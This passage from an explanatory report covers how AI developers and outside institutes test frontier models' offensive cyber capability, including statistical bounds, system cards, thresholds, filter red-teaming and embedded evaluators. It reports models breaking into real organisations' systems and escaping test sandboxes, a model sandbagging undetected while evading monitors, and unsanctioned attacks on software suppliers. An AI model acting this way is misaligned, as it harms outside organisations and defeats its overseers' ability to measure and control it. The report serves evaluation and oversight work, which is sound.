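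Military buyers also need limits on harm. The commander wants to know that the depot agent will almost never reach the hospital and that defenders will seldom detect it. But in the instruction, collateral damage mostly refers to harm from American forces deliberately using the tool against a chosen target. Misuse and co-optability are closer to the AI evaluator's main worry, that other people will use the model for their own attacks.

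### One set of runs, two bounds

The difference affects how people interpret the same test results. Suppose testers run the depot agent ten times on a cyber range and it shuts down the server three times. The observed success rate is 30%, but with so few runs, the agent's true rate could be much lower or higher.

The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method puts limits on that uncertainty. For three successes in ten runs, the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 9%, the success rate at which an agent would succeed three or more times only 5% of the time. The corresponding upper bound is about 61%, the rate at which it would succeed three or fewer times only 5% of the time.

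An agent with success rate *p* fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This probability equals 0.05 when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. An agent that fails all ten runs could therefore still have a success rate of about one in four.

| Successes in 10 runs | 95% lower bound | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 26% |
| 3 | 9% | 61% |
| 10 | 74% | 100% |

A buyer looks at the lower bound on an agent's success rate, while a risk evaluator looks at the upper bound. Suppose a commander will accept the agent only if it succeeds at least half the time, and an AI company wants stronger safeguards for any model that could do so. Three successes in ten runs would satisfy neither, because the true rate could be as low as 9% or as high as 61%. The same observed rate over 100 runs would narrow the bounds to about 22% and 38%. The commander would then reject the agent, and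 the company could conclude that the agent's success rate on this particular test was below the 50% threshold.

Testers need many runs to show that success is rare. They need 59 runs without a success to bring the upper bound on the success rate below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. These runs can be expensive if each one occupies a large range for a day.

Attackers may also be able to try repeatedly. If the agent's success rate were 26%, ten independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The commander may get only one attempt, because a failed attack can alert the depot's defenders, whereas a criminal who can use the same model against hundreds of companies can tolerate many failures.

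All these bounds assume that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Repeated runs of an AI agent can easily break these assumptions. If a faulty connection to one software tool caused all ten failures, the ten runs provide closer to one run's worth of evidence, and one failed run leaves an upper bound of 95% on the chance of success. Runs also stop being independent if the agent keeps notes from earlier attempts, or if the testers do not restore the network between runs.

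Even if the runs are independent, the bounds apply only to the test article on the kind of target tested. An attacker who gave the same model better tools or more computing time might succeed far more often than 26%, and testers would not discover this by doing more runs with the original set-up.

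## Developers' internal cyber evaluations

Before AI companies release a new model, they test how well it can attack computer systems. They publish at least some of the results in a system card, the safety report that accompanies the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one such procedure in detail. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and uses cyber results to decide what safeguards a model needs before broad release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make the GPT and Gemini models respectively, also compare test results with capability thresholds, the levels at which a developer's own framework calls for stronger protection.

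### Choosing the version, tools and budget

A model keeps changing during training, so a developer first has to choose a version to test. Anthropic saves copies, known as snapshots or checkpoints, at various points. It evaluates several, then bases its final decision on the version it intends to release and the trend in the earlier results. The cyber scores in the card come from the final snapshot.

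Testers also have to reduce refusals. A model that refuses to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) scores zero, however skilled it is. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran its capability tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. Fable's filters consistently flagged the cyber tests and, on most interfaces, sent the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable would therefore have scored almost the same as Opus 4.8, which would have revealed little about the new model. The November 2026 versions have the same arrangement (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

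To reduce refusals during testing, a developer may have to test an older version of a model instead of the newest one. For some biology tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which had no safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores. That snapshot still refused occasionally.

Testers then connect the model to a harness, the software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. They also limit how long the model may work. For ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Anthropic allowed 300 turns per attempt. In half the runs, the harness prompted the model to continue if it stopped early without a full exploit. ExploitGym, a larger test of exploit writing, had limits of two and six hours.

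Anthropic ran ExploitBench with the plain harness that comes with it, instead of one built for Claude. This makes models easier to compare, but a serious attacker would use the best tools available, so the score may understate what the model can do.

### From short exercises to real software

Developers used to rely heavily on capture-the-flag exercises. Cybench, a well-known collection of them, is now saturated, meaning models score so close to the maximum that a better one can hardly score higher. According to AI World, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 17% of the Cybench tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them given 30 attempts, and a Mythos model then solved them all on the first attempt. The hardest task had taken teams of human experts almost 25 hours.

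Exercises based on real software have also become too easy. *CyberGym* contains 1,507 tasks based on past vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. Anthropic used it to test whether a model could reproduce a known vulnerability, but has dropped it because it is saturated. The Mythos 5.1 card instead reports four tests that focus on turning vulnerabilities into exploits.

| Test | What the model starts with | Mythos 5.1 result | Comparison |
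|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Fully patched open-source programs and a place to feed in data, but no clue to any flaw | At least a crash in 78.7% of trials; full control of the program's execution on 17 targets | Mythos 5: 80.0% and 13 |
| Firefox 147 | Crashes that an earlier Claude model found in the browser's JavaScript engine | Working exploits in 245 of 250 trials (98.0%) | Mythos 5: 221 (88.4%); Opus 5: 131 (52.4%) |
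| ExploitBench | 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with the patches that fix them | Full exploits in 222 of 410 runs | Substantially better than Opus 5 |
| ExploitGym | 869 known vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers it | More exploits than Mythos 5 | Substantially better than Opus 5 |

Mythos 5.1 wrote an exploit almost every time in the Firefox test, but in the OSS-Fuzz test it took full control of only 17 targets, out of roughly 830 entry points. These results are compatible because the model started the Firefox test from crashes that another model had already found. The test also left out the browser's process sandbox, which is meant to contain an attacker who has taken over part of the browser. A 98% score therefore does not mean that Mythos 5.1 could break into 98% of computers running Firefox 147. The Firefox test is also close to saturated, because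 a better model could add only five more successes.

Graded scoring makes a test useful for longer. ExploitBench has 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants. Mythos 5.1 completed 11.80 steps on average, and 12.61 when the harness told it to continue. On OSS-Fuzz, it was no better than Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, but more of its attacks gained control of the program, an improvement that a simple count of crashes would not have shown.

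Testers must also check that the model has not taken a shortcut. ExploitBench checks each step automatically and repeats the challenge with the program's memory arranged differently, so a model cannot succeed by copying an address that worked once. In *ExploitGym*, the agent has to retrieve a secret that it can read only by running unauthorised code. A second AI agent then checks whether the exploit used the intended vulnerability. In Anthropic's runs, both agents used the same model, so the same misunderstanding of the task could affect both the attempt and the marking.

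To test whether a model can move through a network and complete an attack, a developer needs longer scenarios or a cyber range. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for its newer model, includes a scenario-based test called CyScenarioBench, on which Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. On CVE Rediscovery, named after the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. Even some difficult ranges are close to the limit of what they can measure. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, completed the UK AI Security Institute's hardest range in all 12 tests, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

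Automated tests work best when the designer knows what counts as success. When a model appears to have found an unknown flaw in a web browser, there is no known answer to check it against, so specialists have to judge whether the flaw is real and how much it matters. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the kernel, or core, of an operating system, and built working exploits for them. This is stronger evidence of danger than a high score on old vulnerabilities, because software makers have had no chance to fix the new ones.

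### Comparing the results with a threshold

Developers then decide whether the results put a model above a threshold. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes an emerging consensus on the core cyber thresholds. Developers still word these thresholds quite differently.

| Developer and level | What the level means | Models |
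|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Tier 1 | Meaningful technical help with cyber operations that use known techniques; large operations still depend on people | Mythos 5.1 |
| Anthropic, Tier 2 | Complete, autonomous operations, with new offensive capabilities and the ability to adapt in order to stay inside a target | Mythos 5.1 is getting closer but has not reached it |
| OpenAI, Critical | Either working exploits for unknown vulnerabilities of all severities in many well-protected critical systems, without human help, or complete new attacks on well-protected targets from only a high-level goal | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
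| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | The point at which a model may pose severe risks; an alert threshold lies below it | Gemini 3.1 Pro, which preceded Gemini 4, reached the alert threshold only |

The OpenAI wording comes from OpenAI's account of preparing to release Astra, and the GPT-6.2 ratings come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' documents, reported the Gemini 3.1 Pro result.

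A model could easily be rated Critical by OpenAI and Tier 1 by Anthropic. OpenAI's Critical rating requires only that a model produce the exploits, even if it never carries out a whole attack. Anthropic's Tier 2 requires complete operations as well as new offensive capability. Anthropic lists similar CyScenarioBench scores for Mythos 5.1 (61.7%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber (61%). It placed Mythos 5.1 in its lower tier, while OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical. But the two scores are weak evidence of equal skill, because the two companies' results come from different tasks.

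The word "novel" is also ambiguous. Anthropic had "yet to see novel offensive capability" from Mythos 5.1, although the model could crash most of the fully patched programs in the OSS-Fuzz test. The company seems to mean new methods of attack rather than new bugs. It gives no score at which a model would enter Tier 2.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards on his blog, objects to this vagueness. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic gathers data on its main risk categories and then decides by "vibes", although he thought most of the decisions were good. For biology, he asked what higher number would have triggered the next threshold. The same question applies to the cyber tiers. A fixed score would be easier to check, but it would soon become useless if the test saturated or a company trained its model on similar tasks. A developer could address both problems by stating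 in advance what combination of results would change its decision and explaining any later change of test.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is a good example of the upper-bound reasoning that a risk evaluator needs. While the tests were still under way, OpenAI announced that preliminary results were too strong for it to rule out the Critical level. It strengthened security without waiting for proof that Astra had reached that level.

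Ruling out a capability level is difficult if the model might be hiding its ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected in tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors. This does not show that Astra held back in the cyber evaluations, and its Critical rating makes that less of a worry, but a low score from a similar model would be harder to trust.

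### A threshold is not a specification

Internal AI evaluations are much like developmental testing. The developer can start months before outsiders have the model, run the same test on successive snapshots and read the full record of every attempt. If a model crashes a program but cannot take control of it, the record can show where the model got stuck, much as a laboratory test could show which part of the radio failed in the cold.

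Developers' internal cyber evaluations have a different purpose from developmental testing, however. The radio's contract specified a voice link at five kilometres, so a prototype that reached only four would go back to the engineers. A capability threshold does not specify how good at hacking a model should be. A model that crosses it is not necessarily defective, and the company usually responds by strengthening the protection around the model.

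There are good reasons not to treat offensive cyber capability itself as a fault. Defenders need models that can find vulnerabilities, and the Frontier Model Forum wants companies to take these defensive benefits into account. The skill may also be difficult to remove without damaging others, because programming and troubleshooting are useful for attacking software as well as for writing it. Anthropic did not optimise Claude Sonnet 5 for cyber work, and when it released the model, it attributed any cyber skill mainly to general capabilities.

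The find, fix and verify loop fits the safeguards much better. Fable 5.1 has a two-stage filter. A probe first examines the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything related to cyber work. A separate language model then reads the flagged conversations, and its verdict and the probe's together determine which are blocked. Anthropic trained the second model on harmful exchanges, had automated attackers look for ways past it, and added their attacks to the training data.

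To test the safeguards, Anthropic gives an automated attacker up to 400 calls to the protected model. The attacker can see when the filter has blocked it, go back to an earlier point and try something else. Its tasks include encrypting a victim's files in a closed environment, and a program checks whether it has encrypted them. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5. Contractors and Anthropic's own testers also attacked the safeguards, and neither found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) of critical severity.

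Engineers can make a safeguard look better than it is by training it to stop only the attacks they already know. OpenAI guards against this by generating half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests with an attacker model not used to produce training data. It also reruns jailbreaks from earlier test periods to check whether old weaknesses have returned.

The filter can also fail by blocking a programmer who only wants to fix a bug. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. A developer could write a real specification for the filter, such as the maximum share of harmful requests it may let through and the maximum share of legitimate requests it may block. Engineers would then have a requirement to meet, as the radio's designers did.

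### What shifting left means for a model

For a model, shifting left means testing it before training is complete and before employees start using it. Anthropic does the first by testing successive snapshots during training. These tests can reveal a rapid rise in capability while the company still has time to prepare stronger safeguards or slow the project.

A developer can start even earlier by training smaller models in the same way, measuring them and predicting how the large model will perform. Anthropic also tracks an index that combines its models' scores on many benchmarks. When a new model is close to the established trend, the developer has some reason to expect similar progress in the next model.

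*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the company's latest framework, describes tracked capability levels, another way to get an earlier warning. The framework, which Google DeepMind dates to April 2026, introduced these levels. They trigger an assessment and proportionate protection when a risk becomes significant but is still below the critical level.

Testing before internal use matters because a model can do harm before its release. A thief can copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, much more easily than a prototype missile. A company may also give an unreleased model access to its own computers and let it work for hours with little supervision.

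OpenAI's framework therefore requires safeguards even for internal use of a model with Astra's cyber capability. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and restricted access to them. It monitored all work in which the model used tools, and the monitoring system could alert staff who were able to stop a task. Before most employees could use Astra as a coding agent, it had to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model respects the limits on its behaviour, and go through a period of restricted use. OpenAI paused any work that did not comply.

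Anthropic also reviews models before deploying them internally, as described in its *Risk Report* (2026). The report covers unreleased models too, so a model can be scrutinized without a public launch.

Early tests can themselves be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. One, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the open internet. The models had no cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

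The Pentagon's rules for offensive tools require a hazard assessment before the test plan is complete, and these incidents show why AI developers need one too. Telling a model that it is isolated does not isolate it, so testers have to check the connections themselves and watch for traffic leaving the range. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four incidents, so reviewing transcripts after the test was a poor substitute for a closed network. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further incident of similar or worse severity. More recently, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape from its test environment.

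### When early results stop being reliable

Testing an early snapshot can seriously underestimate the finished model's capability, because later training may add skills the snapshot lacked. A developer that tested only an early snapshot would have results for a different test article from the one it released.

Forecasts based only on older models can also fail, and one for Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, would have been too low. Opus 4.6 turned vulnerabilities in Firefox 147 into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it obtained 181 working exploits. The company's general index also jumped at Mythos Preview, and Anthropic later concluded that the whole trend line had moved upward once, without becoming steeper.

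Exploit writing may be especially prone to such jumps because one mistake can ruin a long attack. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and the model has the same independent chance of completing each one. With a 60% chance per step, the whole attack succeeds about 0.6% of the time. At 90% it succeeds about 35% of the time, and at 98% about 82% of the time. A test that records only complete attacks could therefore record almost no successes while the model was improving quickly at every step. Recording partial progress, as ExploitBench does, gives more warning.

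Better tools can have the same effect without any further training. OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, about four weeks after the model itself and added an appendix on them to Astra's system card. The model had already been tested, but an agent that works continuously is a new test article and may be able to do things that Astra could not do in a short session.

The Pentagon's triggers for retesting, such as new software or new attack techniques, have close counterparts for AI models.

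| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| More training, or a marked rise in general ability | Capability and safeguards, even if the training had nothing to do with cyber work |
| New tools, a better harness or more computing per task | Capability of the model with the new set-up |
| Looser filters or access for a new group of users | Safeguards under the new rules |
| A new jailbreak | Safeguards, including those of older models still in use |
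| A new method that brings out more of a model's skill | Capability, including that of models already rated below a threshold |
| A saturated or faulty test | The same capability, with a harder or corrected test |

A full evaluation after every small change would cost too much. Anthropic skips some of its most laborious studies for models that do not advance the frontier of capability, because the studies are unlikely to change the risk assessment. Skipping them is reasonable if quick tests can show that a model is weaker. It is less safe when the model gets better tools, since an older model with a good harness may outperform a newer one without it. A developer could screen every change with a short, fixed set of difficult tasks, and repeat the full evaluation whenever the results improve by more than an agreed margin.

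### The case for and against developers as testers

Developers have the best access to their own models. They can test unfinished snapshots, switch off individual safeguards, examine the model's internal activity and start testing a new version the day training produces it. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had ten business days of access when it assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, and it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. An outside tester with such limited access may ask better questions than the developer but will have trouble producing as much data.

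The people who train a model also know which prompts and tools it handles well, so they should be able to draw out more of its ability. But they may share assumptions about how it will behave, and their knowledge has limits. In the four intrusions, models reached real systems during tests that a partner had built, and Anthropic found out only when it later searched the transcripts.

The main objection to internal evaluations is that the company makes money from the model it is judging. A rating below the threshold can mean an earlier release, fewer restrictions and less spending on safeguards. A programme manager with a deadline has a similar interest in an easy test.

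Commercial interest can also push scores upward. Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2 lists the model's cyber results alongside its price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Security teams are more likely to pay for a model that finds difficult bugs, so the most convenient result for a company would be a model that scores impressively on benchmarks but remains just below the level that requires costly protection.

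OpenAI rated Astra Critical and accepted restrictions on its use, which is evidence against the suspicion that developers will always avoid such a finding. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, Astra could initially help with defensive tasks such as secure code review, but the company blocked exploit writing. Developers still have an incentive to avoid a Critical rating, though, and a model close to the threshold would be a harder test of a company's honesty than one that had clearly crossed it.

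Selective reporting is harder to detect than a false score. Neither of the two cyber tests on the Mythos 5.2 product page is among the four capability tests in the Mythos 5.1 card. A company can have a good reason to replace a test, and the Firefox result was already at 98%. But a company could also drop a test because the new result was embarrassing, and the published record would look the same.

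Evaluations that use the same named test may not use the same set of tasks. *ExploitGym* describes 898 tasks, while Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 evaluation used 869. Android Central reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, but comparing these scores with Anthropic's would be risky without knowing the task list, harness, time limit and scoring method behind each one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) helps readers by separating the tests that inform the Critical rating from those it reports only for information.

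The contractor for a major weapon is not allowed to help set the criteria for its operational test, but an AI developer writes the threshold, chooses the tests and interprets the scores for its own model. The developer could give up some of that freedom by publishing, before the final run, which results it will report and which results would move the model to a higher level.

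## Outside testing before release

Developers also let outsiders test some of their models before release. The testers include two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as well as nonprofits such as METR and contractors such as the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes these assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about critical capabilities and safeguards.

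Most of these testers' work fits the Pentagon's category of developmental testing better than operational testing, even though none of them belongs to the developer.

### From agreement to publication

The UK institute, AISI, had begun testing models before release by February 2024, according to the dated list of its work on its website. That April, the UK and US institutes agreed to test models jointly. At the end of the year, they published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

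METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 illustrates the steps (METR, 2026). METR first signed a standard nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI then gave it remote access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while reasoning, which can help a tester tell whether the model cannot do a task or is not trying. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its own agent harness and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR ran the model on its own suite of software tasks and wrote a report that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve before publication.

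METR had much less freedom in this case than the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who may give views to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. METR disclosed that its work was subject to review, so readers can take that into account, but they cannot tell whether the review changed anything.

Testers may also have little time (METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1), and they have to contain the models they test. In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. AISI described new security measures for its evaluations that October.

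### Mythos Preview on the UK institute's ranges

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. The first is a set of capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. AISI ran each of the harder tasks five times, with up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per run. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

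AISI built cyber ranges to test whole attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines on four subnets, or separate sections. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no passwords. It has to explore, find vulnerabilities, steal login details and move from machine to machine until it controls the whole network. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

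Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. The three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18 steps, which is already a long way into the network.

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview did not complete the range. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at industrial attacks, because it got stuck in the part that covers ordinary office computing.

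AISI limited each range attempt to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. Other test conditions favoured the attacker. The ranges had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real networks often have, and the model was not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks by itself once somebody had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

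### A newer checkpoint and GPT-5.5

A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had also given this checkpoint to its partners. AISI had therefore first tested a different, apparently weaker version than the one the partners received.

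The newer checkpoint succeeded in six of its ten runs and the older one in three of ten, a difference that could be due to chance. If the two checkpoints were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, the older one would get three or fewer about 18% of the time. The completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that its estimate of what the best models can do may change with later versions of the same model, even without a new release.

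AISI had meanwhile evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the same two kinds of test. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reported an average success rate of 71.4% on the hardest capture-the-flag tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The Decoder noted that this gap was within the margin of error, and gave 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 73% AISI had published earlier, perhaps because the set of tasks differed. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve one reverse-engineering task, which involves working out how a program works without its source code. AISI thought a human expert could need about 12 hours.

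Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. In a later post, AISI reported three of ten and did not explain the difference. With so few runs, one more success makes little difference to the conclusion, because the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 51% for two successes and 61% for three. GPT-5.5 did not complete Cooling Tower.

AISI also uses its capture-the-flag tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos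 Preview and GPT-5.5 then both did substantially better than the new trend predicted.

The low token limit leads to underestimates of what the models can do, but AISI kept it to compare models over time. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of more than eight hours on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, so horizons such as "16 minutes" are less precise than they look.

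### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, when people could use the model but not yet download it. The timing was sensible because a developer can later restrict a hosted model but cannot recall weights that others have copied. CAISI had also tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, after it could obtain the model through ordinary channels.

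CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, within the usual limit of 100 million tokens. It averaged 17 steps across all ten attempts and about 15 across the nine it didn't complete. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, averaged 11.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3's score came entirely from partial progress, because it did not complete a full exploit for any of the 41 vulnerabilities. The most capable models completed full exploits for an average of 20 vulnerabilities.

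CAISI normally combines results from several benchmarks on one scale, where an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. For example, 400 more points would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 50% to about 91%. Kimi K3's place on this scale was less certain than the other models' because Moonshot's hosting set-up limited which tests the institutes could run, so they had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone.

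The institutes turned off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full capability. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so anyone with access to the model could have asked for the same help.

| Model | Complete runs of The Last Ones | Average steps (of 32) | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | Not completed |
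| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | No average published in the text | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 | No average published in the text | Not completed |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | Not in the joint assessment |

Kimi K3 got about as far on average as Opus 4.6 had. That roughly agrees with a separate AISI comparison in July, which found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. One success in ten attempts is also little reassurance, since the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 39%. The institutes called the assessment preliminary, and AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on its other cyber tasks once the weights were public.

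At least some of these tests have since become too easy for the newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest range in all 12 attempts, which puts the 95% lower bound on its success rate there at about 78%. AISI has also started to test what models do without being asked. In simulations it published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A capability test might not reveal this behavior, because the testers tell the model to attack.

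### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers have usually received models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Its main example is an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before the final checkpoint existed, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider cannot examine by sending prompts to a model.

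An embedded evaluator works inside the company instead. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment, desks, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

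A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research would look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. METR would examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit, would review internal tests for problems such as deception, and Goodfire would analyse what happens inside models during training.

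The terms differ considerably. The table draws on the companies' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and statements by OpenAI and Apollo quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | Access | Redaction | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's risk teams have them | Anthropic may remove predefined kinds of sensitive information and decides what belongs to them | Anthropic has no veto over findings |
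| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request removal of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports; information from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected internal tests and transcripts | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
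| METR at OpenAI | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | OpenAI may remove confidential information | METR publishes, but OpenAI may ask for a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | OpenAI may remove confidential information | Goodfire will publish some findings, but mainly writes for OpenAI's researchers |

These projects are useful precedents, even though none of them tests offensive cyber capability, because an embedded cyber tester would need the same kind of access and would meet the same restrictions.

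METR's first results from Anthropic show that redaction can keep important evidence from readers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster.

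METR also wrote that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which is broader than the predefined categories EconoTimes describes. The two statements may refer to different agreements, since METR's team started in August, two months before the announcement.

Closer access can leave readers with less evidence, because an evaluator who sees more secrets reaches better-informed conclusions but has to ask readers to take more of them on trust. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a lighter pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

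METR has shown that it will disagree with the developer hosting it. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers relying only on a developer's own report could easily have missed that this question was open.

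OpenAI's terms drew more criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides on requests for further access, though Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.

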